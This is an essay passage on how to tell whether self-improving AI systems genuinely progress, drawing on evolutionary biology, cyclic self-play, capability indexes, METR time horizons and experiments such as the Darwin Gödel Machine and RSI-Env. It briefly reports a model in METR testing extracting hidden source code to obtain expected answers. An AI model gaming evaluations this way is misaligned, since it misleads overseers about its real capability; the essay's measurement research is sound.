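For example, suppose half of a population of microbes grows at a rate of 0.2 a year, the other half shrinks at the same rate, and offspring are exactly like their parents. The average growth rate is zero, and the variance in growth rates is 0.2², or 0.04. At first, the growing type's share rises at a rate of 0.1 a year, and its growth rate is 0.4 above the other type's, so selection raises the average by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 a year. If crowding lowers both growth rates by 0.04 a year, the average stays at zero.

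Price thought the theorem was correct but disappointing. He wrote that selection constantly tends to improve a species' fit to the conditions of an instant earlier, but because those conditions keep changing, this tendency "does not necessarily get anywhere" by any fixed standard. The critic makes the same objection to self-improving intelligence. The objection leaves open whether a particular case shows progress by a fixed standard.

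Frank and Slatkin (1992) defend the split in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* with a model of how many eggs birds lay. A bird's clutch depends on how many eggs it can raise per unit of land and on the size of its territory, and more aggressive birds get more land. Suppose the average bird lays four eggs, and then the whole population becomes twice as aggressive. The total area hasn't changed, so each bird still has the same territory and lays four eggs. But a single new bird in the old population would get twice the land and lay eight eggs, while a single old bird in the new population would lay two. The new type lays more eggs than the old type in either population, even though the average clutch stays at four.

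Frank and Slatkin also consider birds that become better at raising eggs on a given area. The population then grows until territories shrink enough to cancel the gain. Clutches return to their original size, but there are more birds. The aggressive birds, by contrast, gain only an advantage over less aggressive birds. A self-improving system could be like either kind of bird, and we couldn't tell which from its score against its current rivals.

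Grafen does not share Price's disappointment. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, he argues that Fisher explained selection's part badly but that the intuition behind it is simple and robust.

### A yeast that lost to its ancestor

In the bird example, the new type was better in both settings. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) reports a real case in which a new type was better in only one. Lang's laboratory had grown about 600 populations of yeast for 1,000 generations and frozen samples along the way, so the researchers could thaw an ancestor and grow it alongside its descendants. They took cells from generations 0, 335 and 1,000 of one population and had them compete in pairs.

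| Later cells | Earlier cells | Advantage of the later cells |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 335 | Generation 0 | 3.8% |
| Generation 1,000 | Generation 335 | 1.2% |
| Generation 1,000 | Generation 0 | often negative |
| Generation 1,000 | Generation 0, cured of its virus | 4.3% |

If the gains had simply added up, the last generation would have been about 5% fitter than the first. Instead it often lost.

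The cause was a virus inside the original yeast that made the cells produce a toxin and kept them immune to it. By generation 335, the line no longer produced the toxin but was still immune. By generation 1,000, it had also lost its immunity, which did no harm while none of the surrounding cells produced the toxin. When the researchers mixed these late cells with their ancestor, the ancestor poisoned them. The late cells could still win if they made up a large enough share of the mixture at the start.

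The virus decayed because its copies compete with one another inside each cell, and copies with a damaged toxin gene tended to win. Mutations in the yeast's own genes also made the yeast grow better, so the late cells beat the virus-free ancestor whatever the starting mixture. Buskirk and colleagues checked 142 populations and found that about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by the end, and about a tenth had lost both the toxin and the immunity. The conditions for such a reversal are therefore fairly common, though the team traced the full sequence in only one population.

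The late yeast does better than its ancestor where there is no toxin and often worse where there is, like the agent that scored 0.25. It is also a clear example of the critic's worry, because the yeast's own evolution had removed the toxin from its surroundings. A program that deleted a security check after years without an attack would run a similar risk. In *Failure to progress*, a commentary on the experiment, Greig and Ono (2021) write that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true if we measure fitness in competition with the original yeast, but both steps were improvements under the conditions at the time.

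### Going round in circles

Of the three yeasts, the second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first often beats the third. Cycles like this can arise whenever we judge agents against each other, because an agent's opponent is part of its environment.

Many game-playing programs learn by *self-play*, in which each new version trains against the one before. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this method relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier ones. Suppose version 1 always plays rock, version 2 paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock. Each version beats the one before, yet version 4 is the same as version 1. Against a fixed opponent that plays each move a third of the time, all four versions win as often as they lose.

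Most games that people enjoy also reward skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) separates skill from circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with a method called *Nash clustering*. The method starts with a table of how each strategy does against every other, and finds a mix of strategies that no strategy beats on average. The strategies in that mix form the top cluster. They are then removed, and the process repeats with the rest. A strategy's level in the ranking measures skill, and the size of its cluster shows how much circling happens at that level.

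Suppose there are three experts and three beginners. Within each group, one plays rock, one paper and one scissors. Every expert beats every beginner, except that the beginner who plays paper beats the expert who plays rock. An equal mix of the experts still beats each beginner on average, so the experts form the top cluster and the beginners form the one below. Going from beginner to expert is progress, but an expert who switches from rock to paper has only moved within the top cluster, where each expert beats one of the others and loses to the other.

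This ranking depends on which experts are in the table. If we leave out the expert who plays scissors, the expert who plays paper beats everyone else and gets a separate cluster, so switching from rock to paper counts as progress.

Czarnecki and colleagues applied the method to nine real games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four and a small version of Go, typically using about 1,000 computer players for each. The clusters were largest at middling levels of skill and smaller near the top and bottom, so the picture is shaped like a spinning top. They also proved that full-sized Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, the players signal their strategies with their early moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Nobody would play like that, but the proof shows that beating the previous version every time is little guarantee of overall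 improvement.

Circles don't always become rarer as players improve. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) reports that among the agents trained for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, the number of circular relations correlated strongly with strength, unlike in simpler games such as Hex. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) offers another way to separate rank from circularity, by breaking a table of results into simple component games. Apart from borderline cases, each component is either entirely a matter of rank or entirely circular.

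### Keeping old opponents and old tests

The most direct way to avoid going in circles is to test each new version against all its ancestors. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a game in which short programs called warriors try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A language model wrote and revised the warriors, and each round produced a new champion. When new warriors fought up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%.

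Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions on 317 human-written warriors that the champions had not faced in training. Champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of them, even when each new warrior had trained against only its predecessor. So a series of versions can contain many circles and still improve by a fixed standard.

Testing against ancestors takes far more matches as versions accumulate. If every version plays each earlier one once, 100 versions need 4,950 matches and 1,000 versions need almost half a million. Each new opponent also counts for less as the list grows, so a new kind of threat has little effect on the total. Czarnecki and colleagues found that a smaller group of opponents can be enough. In their experiments, training with a small group kept cycling through the same strategies, but above a certain group size it nearly always reached the best ones.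 There is no simple way to know that size in advance, and in purely circular games no size was enough.

Success against ancestors may also be a poor guide to success against other opponents. When Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors against one human-written opponent each, the warriors collectively beat or tied with 96% of the 294 opponents, but a single warrior did so with only 28% on average.

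In a *time-shift experiment*, biologists use frozen samples to test a host against parasites from its past, present and future. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that this is necessary because tests between contemporaries may show hardly any change if both sides keep adapting. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes an experiment in which bacteria were most resistant to ancestral viruses and least resistant to viruses from 15 generations in the future.

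The results can also show whether improvements are accumulating. According to *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, they are if later hosts always do better against a given parasite. If the parasite's contemporaries do better than both earlier and later hosts, each side is only keeping up with the other, and hosts lose old defences as they gain new ones. Software developers can make the same comparison by running saved versions on old tests, as long as those tests still run. They also have to decide whether it matters when a new version fails a test of something nobody needs any more.

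### When the test changes with the system

Some AI systems now write their own training problems. In *R-Zero* (2025), two copies of a language model train together. One copy, the challenger, earns rewards for writing questions at the edge of the other's ability. The other, the solver, earns rewards for answering them, so the questions should get harder as the solver improves. The solver's results on its current questions are therefore a poor measure of its progress.

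Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran this method for ten rounds and measured the solver on seven fixed mathematics tests. Its average score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. The environment had deteriorated, as the share of questions that made sense, in samples of 200, fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The filter that chose questions for training made this worse, since only about 28% of the questions it kept were valid.

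To test whether bad questions were part of the cause, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 of the questions and another on the same set with its 507 invalid questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 on the seven tests, and the other averaged 46.5. They then designed a version of the method that rejects invalid questions and penalises repeated ones. After ten rounds, its solver scored 5.75 points higher than the starting model.

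*R-Diverse* (2026) notes that the challenger can also keep returning to old types of questions, because such systems typically enforce variety only within the current batch. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that found self-play collapses unless something controls what enters the training data and ties the rewards to reality.

Fixed tests revealed the decline in R-Zero, but they become less useful as models improve. The starting model already scored 88.6% on one of the seven tests, which left little room to show improvement. For some work, such as writing scientific papers, there is no fixed test, and the judge may have to improve along with the system.

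In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) handle a changing environment by dividing the search for better agents into periods and keeping the judge fixed within each. A new judge takes over only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, and the system discards every score that depended on the old judge. Each change of judge permanently reordered the candidates, so they name a best paper writer only for each period and use a panel of four fixed reviewers to compare writers afterwards. At about the same search cost, the panel accepted 38.8% of the papers from a writer developed with changing judges and 21.8% from one developed with an unchanging judge. All four reviewers accepted more of the first writer's papers. However, the strictest accepted only 2% against 1%, a difference that could be due to chance, and one of the four came from the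 same search as the first writer.

When the judge changes, old candidates have to be scored again. Doing this after every evaluation would make the amount of scoring grow with the square of the number of evaluations. Letting the judge change only after the number of evaluations has doubled limits the total re-scoring to twice the original number of evaluations.

Reporting both parts of a score change also takes extra runs, since the old agent must be tested in the new environment and the new agent in the old one. Sometimes one of those runs isn't possible. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, describe a system that forecasts real events and improves alongside a program that writes harder questions for it. For evaluation, they switch off the part that targets the system's weaknesses, so the questions don't become harder just because the system improved. They also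 entered it in a public contest with new questions every week, and it ranked first for three weeks in a row. But the contest rates systems against one another, so a system's rating can rise because its rivals got worse.

Running the old and new forecasters on the same week's questions would show which is better now. Last year's questions are harder to reuse, because the answers are public and the new version may have learned them. A fair test with those questions would need a saved copy of the evidence available at the time and a new version that had never seen the outcomes. Otherwise we can compare the two versions only in the new environment.

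## Whether abilities rise together in practice

Like the yeast, software can improve in one setting while getting worse in another. How often this happens to AI models is an empirical question. If models that do better at one task usually do better at the others, most reasonable weightings of the tasks will rank the models in a similar order, and it matters less that nobody can prove one weighting correct. Alexander's defence of the word "strength" relied on abilities rising together in this way, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they will in AI.

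### What one number leaves out

Here are the scores of three invented models on three tasks. The last column contains the same scores for each task, distributed differently among the models.

| Model | Correlated scores | Same scores, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 |
| Z | 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 |

In the middle column, Z is best at every task, and Y ranks above X whenever the third task has less than two-thirds of the weight. In the last column, each model is best at one task and worst at another, and we can rank the three in any order by changing the weights.

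*Principal components analysis* is a standard way to measure this difference. It rescales the tasks so that each has the same spread of scores, then finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that accounts for as much of the variation among the models as possible. The second component accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on. The first component accounts for 79% of the variation in the middle column but only 50% in the last, which is the lowest possible share with three models and three tasks.

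### Models and benchmarks on one scale

Real data have many gaps, because different models take different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. To compare models that had never taken the same test, they assumed that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Then

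predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%, and the slope (α) sets how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A fitting program adjusts C, D and α to bring the predictions as close as possible to the actual scores. The predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or if you stretch the scale and reduce the slopes to match. Ho and colleagues therefore used a benchmark called WinoGrande to fix the scale's zero and unit by convention.

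On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the later o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 17%, 65% and 93% respectively on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4.

Taken literally, the formula implies that a model with a higher C should do better on every benchmark, as long as the slopes are positive. Ho and colleagues don't believe this is exactly true, but they wanted to see how well the simplest assumption would fit the scores, and it fit quite well. The predictions accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, on average, for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These are the same scores they used to fit the formula, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

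The exceptions differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise their models for different things.

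They also cite a principal components analysis that Greg Burnham published in 2025, using essentially the same data. Two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched their capability score. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Some contrast of this kind was almost bound to appear, because if the first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, the method forces the second to give some positive weights and others negative ones. The data determine which benchmarks fall on which side. Here coding and vision are on opposite sides, as they are among the exceptions to the formula.

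Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho and Denain work, applies the same method to 41 benchmarks to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a scale with larger numbers. For example, one version of GPT-5 nano scores about 139 on the index and 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while a version of GPT-5 mini scores about 142 and 19%.

The choice of benchmarks affects such an index much like explicit weights would, although nobody chooses those weights. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A collection with more coding tests would presumably favour Claude models, and one with more image tests would favour Gemini. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

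Anthropic has adapted the method for its own use. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page about the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The internal and public data overlap too little for anyone to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR reviewed the company's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier.

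### Hours of human work

METR measures capability in hours of human work, using a measure it calls the *time horizon*. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to a model's results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

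How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have since grown a lot. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at around 16 hours, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Of its 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the times for the rest.

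In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) states that capabilities relevant to AI research are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

The required success rate matters too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon on record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Someone who needs reliable results on short tasks might have seen no improvement. (METR corrected an error in its fitting the following March, so these figures may have changed.)

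Ho and colleagues checked how well their capability score predicts the time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, the line is

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Single benchmarks usually predicted the horizon less well, with a median of 62%. Surprisingly, predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than always guessing the average, even though it is a coding benchmark and METR's tasks are mostly software. If abilities were largely separate, we would expect a coding test to beat a broad index at predicting success on software tasks. This is some of the better evidence for a general factor, though each of these comparisons involved only a couple of dozen models at most.

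### Uneven abilities can still rise together

METR calls AI capabilities "jagged" compared with people's. It has found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, its coding agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models to users.

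These figures are consistent with abilities rising together. Jaggedness is how much one model's results differ between tasks, while a correlation depends on how models compare with one another on each task. If the third task in the invented example were hard enough to lower every model's score by 0.3, the profiles would change, but the correlations and the ranking of the models would stay the same. Between March and October, the results of OpenAI's agents rose on both medium and long tasks, from 23% to 46% on those that take people two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight.

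Jaggedness matters much more when we compare an AI with a person than with another AI. If the person does better at some tasks and the AI at others, their ranking depends on how much weight each task gets, even if AI models rank in the same order on every task. The old and new versions of a self-improving system will often be easier to rank against each other than against people.

Other evidence counts against a single scale. A forum commenter, tdko, was surprised that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was so good at other things, had a time horizon of only 39 minutes, against about 90 for OpenAI's o3. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, notes that Claude Mythos Preview had an exceptional time horizon but was close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index. He takes this to mean that the model is much better at coding than its predecessors,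 but not necessarily a big step towards broad superintelligence.

AI may also do worse at ordinary work than its test scores suggest. Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on capability indexes greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026, he calculates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time at real research tasks lasting about 16 minutes, and Google's at tasks lasting about 9 minutes. The time horizons estimated from index scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI's models and 41 times as long for Google's.

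Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement, because METR's human testers are new to each task. Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, which would leave a gap of three or four times. A constant gap wouldn't affect the ranking of models. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which is a good reason not to use benchmark trends to forecast real work. But if models keep improving at both benchmarks and real work, even at different speeds, both will still rank the versions in the same order.

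### Where the correlation might come from

A general factor in test scores could partly reflect how people choose the tests. Developers have little use for a benchmark on which new models do no better than old ones, so such benchmarks probably get fewer results and drop out of the data. In the invented example, X scores higher than Y on the third task but lower on the other two. If we dropped the third task as a bad test, the first component's share would rise from 79% to 100%, even though the models hadn't changed. The formula fits popular benchmarks better than less popular ones. That may be because popular benchmarks have more data, but a benchmark might also become popular because its rankings match what people expect.

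Convenience also limits which tasks are tested. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's tasks contrived and lists differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few have a penalty for mistakes. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole. If negotiating skill, for example, rose more slowly than coding skill, or not at all, neither METR's tasks nor most benchmarks would show it.

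Even on a perfect set of tests, two abilities may correlate across models mainly because both improve from year to year. Suppose three companies each release one model a year for three years, and the yearly average rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8 in both coding and vision. Each year, the first company's model is 0.05 above average at coding and 0.05 below at vision, the second company's is the reverse, and the third's is average at both. The correlation between coding and vision is 0.95 across all nine models, but −1 within any one year, because models that are better at coding are always worse at vision.

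Something like this probably happens in the real data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, while the top ten at the time of their study were all within about 0.2 units of each other. Much of the variation in their data is therefore between older and newer models. The evidence from time horizons is weaker for the same reason, since any two abilities that improved over the same years would be correlated. A general factor is informative about models several years apart, but less so about versions released a week apart, and a self-improving system might improve through such closely spaced versions.

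Abilities could also rise together because AI companies work on them all at once. The companies all want models that are good at coding, mathematics and answering questions, and they add computing power and data for all three. These abilities would then rise together even if improving one did nothing for the others. In that case, a system that rewrote itself only to get better at coding might not improve at anything else. To find out whether improvement spreads, researchers would have to train a model on one ability and measure what happened to the rest.

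A factor found in one population of systems may also be absent in another. Nearly all the models on these scales are large language models trained in similar ways. We could add a fourth system to the middle column of the invented table, a specialist that scores 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0 on the three tasks. The third task's correlation would then fall from 0.5 to −0.64 with the first task and from 0.5 to −0.48 with the second. Adding Deep Blue to the systems and chess to the benchmarks would have a similar effect on real data.

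Self-improvement could eventually produce systems that differ from today's models as much as Deep Blue does. One change in design has already happened. The models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were all reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Ho and colleagues could still place them on the same scale as earlier models. But reasoning models are still language models, so this is limited evidence about systems built on other principles.

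### What a breakdown would look like

If models with higher index scores regularly did worse on a whole family of tasks, that would be stronger evidence against a single scale than one surprising result or uneven scores, neither of which would refute it.

We can look for this by using the formula to infer a model's capability from its score. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 2.65 should score 93%. If it scores 60%, it is performing there like a model with a capability of 2.1. That could be bad luck or a faulty benchmark. But suppose a model's scores imply a capability of about 2.9 on each of a dozen software benchmarks and about 2.1 on each of a dozen vision benchmarks, while its successor's scores imply 3.2 and 1.9. The average across the two families rises only from 2.5 to 2.55, even though the successor is much better at software and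 worse at vision.

Separate indexes like Epoch's for software and mathematics make this kind of check possible. Researchers should choose the task families before they see the results, because with 38 benchmarks they could probably find some group on which a new model did worse by chance. They should also include tasks that nobody picked for their ability to separate models. If successive versions kept improving on some of these families while getting worse on others, a single index would no longer be a useful summary, and any claim of improvement would have to name the family.

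## How self-improving systems are tested

Experiments on self-improving systems usually specify a family of tasks, because they need a way to score the system's attempts. To interpret a reported gain, a reader also needs to know which parts of the system could change, which test was used to decide what to keep, and how the system did on tests that weren't used for that decision.

### An agent that edits its own code

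*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. It tests its rewrites on coding tasks, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine looks for proofs. The first agent is a language model and a short program that gives it instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has four steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
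2. A separate language model reads the records of a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

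where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four such children gets 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. Poor versions therefore get a chance to lead somewhere. The best agent on SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real Python projects, had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

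After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves a tool for editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best.

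Here "self" covers only the program around the language model. The model's weights were fixed, as were the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. In the Polyglot run, the agents used one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to edit their code and another, o3-mini, to take the test. In the SWE-bench run, they also had outside help from a model that suggested improvements and could read the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised answers.

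### What self-modification added

The most informative results come from runs with one part of the system switched off.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

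The first two rows show a 30-point gain on SWE-bench. The score rose by 19 points when the original agent did all the editing, and letting improved agents do it added the other 11. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 14 and 10 points. Self-modification also needed the archive, because agents that always edited the latest version gained 3 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the full Polyglot run and averaged 40.7% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The run with a fixed editor scored well below that, at 28%. But they report no repeats of the comparison runs, so the exact contribution of self-modification is uncertain.

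They also assume that an agent that codes better is better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. Later work supports this only in part. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by the performance of all their descendants. According to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an agent's own score in the Huxley-Gödel Machine project predicted the quality of its descendants only weakly, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.44. A score pooled over the descendants predicted it better, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78. The capability profile should therefore list coding skill and the ability to produce better agents separately. The practical benefit of rating agents by their descendants is less clear, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34 of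 60 tasks (56.7%), compared with 32 (53.3%) for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Scores on other tests

The agents' headline scores came from the same benchmark used to select them, so an agent that got lucky was more likely to be selected and also got a higher score. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the selection and 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both, so the gain shrank from 24 points on the selection tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark.

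Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved code with other language models, and tested each evolved agent on the benchmark they had not used to evolve it.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
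| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent did well on this check. Its code helped two models that had no part in the selection, and on Polyglot it did almost as well as the agent that had evolved there. The Polyglot agent's advantage nearly disappeared with another model. Its gains of just over one point are weak evidence of generality, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence too. The Polyglot changes may mostly have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. Transfer between programming languages was better, since an agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

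### Hiding the final test

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use the final evaluation to select updates. A separate controller conducts the evaluation, and the system can't read or change the test. The controller accepts any valid update that runs, even if it doesn't improve the system. The accepted version then carries out the next round, and there are up to ten rounds of three hours each.

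The system starts as Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, inside a minimal program. It may rewrite the program and also train the model, so "self" can cover the weights as well as the code. In one run, the instructions left the direction of improvement open. In three others, the goal was better reasoning, better use of tools or better knowledge. The system received no benchmark names or results during the four runs. Afterwards, the controller tested it on science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME 2026), work at a computer terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and factual questions (SimpleQA).

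| Goal | Science | Mathematics | Terminal | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any changes | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| Open | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Tool use | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

Each run with a stated goal improved on a test that matched that goal. But no final version matched or beat the starting system on every test, even though the instructions were to preserve existing abilities. With the tests weighted equally, the average score rose by 5.5 points in the tool-use run and changed by less than a point in the other three. The tool-use version also ranks above the original under most other weightings. If the other three tests share the remaining weight equally, the original ranks higher only when factual questions get more than about 80% of the weight.

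Some of these changes are tiny. The rise in mathematics from 53.3% to 56.7% is three more correct answers out of 90, and the rise in terminal work from 12.4% to 14.6% is two more tasks out of 89. The knowledge run's loss in science, about 24 questions out of 198, is harder to attribute to chance.

Scores like these tend to rise together across different companies' models. Here they often moved in opposite directions, which fits the suspicion that they usually rise together partly because companies work on every ability at once. But a few runs of one model are weak evidence.

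In each of three more runs, the system was told the name of a benchmark and could request its score on it. Its score reached 60.0% on mathematics and 18.0% on terminal work, but fell from 82.0% to 65.6% on factual questions, even though it could check its results.

Qu and colleagues also had two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, improve the system from outside. Neither did so consistently better than the system itself. When Sol had an open goal, all four scores fell. With feedback from the mathematics test, Sol reached 70.0%, against 60.0% for the self-improving system, but on terminal work the self-improving system scored 18.0%, against 13.5% for Sol and 6.7% for Astra. Both outside models did better on factual questions. However, they spent much less time in the runs without benchmark feedback, where Astra used 4 to 7 hours and Sol little more than one, while the self-improving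 system used 25 to 29 of its 30 hours.

The knowledge run looks most like recursion. The system first rewrote its program, which raised its score on factual questions from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained the model on them, and the score rose to 88%. These results don't show that the first improvement helped produce the second, because the original system might have written equally good examples.

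### Getting better at improving

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes a test for whether self-improvement is recursive. Suppose a robot keeps losing its grip on an object, and the program that scores its attempts counts some of the slips as successes. Correcting the scoring program and retraining the robot would make the robot perform better. The improvement is recursive only if whatever wrote the correction also gets better at writing corrections.

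The test has two stages. In the first, the improver works on new failures twice with the same model, tools and budget, once with the lessons it kept from earlier repairs and once without. Each attempt produces a training procedure, which then trains an identical robot. In the second stage, the improver revises itself, again once with the lessons and once without. The revision that used the lessons must lead to better robots than both the unrevised improver and the other revision.

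Suppose the robots score 0.60 without the lessons and 0.70 with them. The improver passes the first stage. If its revision with the lessons then leads to a score of 0.80, and its revision without them leads to 0.74, it also passes the second stage, because 0.80 is higher than both 0.70 and 0.74. If both revisions led to 0.80, the improver would still have become better at improving robots, but the earlier lessons would have contributed nothing to the revision.

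Withholding lessons is a *frozen-knowledge control*. Having the Darwin Gödel Machine's original agent make every change is a *fixed-improver control*. The second control shows that revising the agent that makes the changes helped, but not which lessons were responsible.

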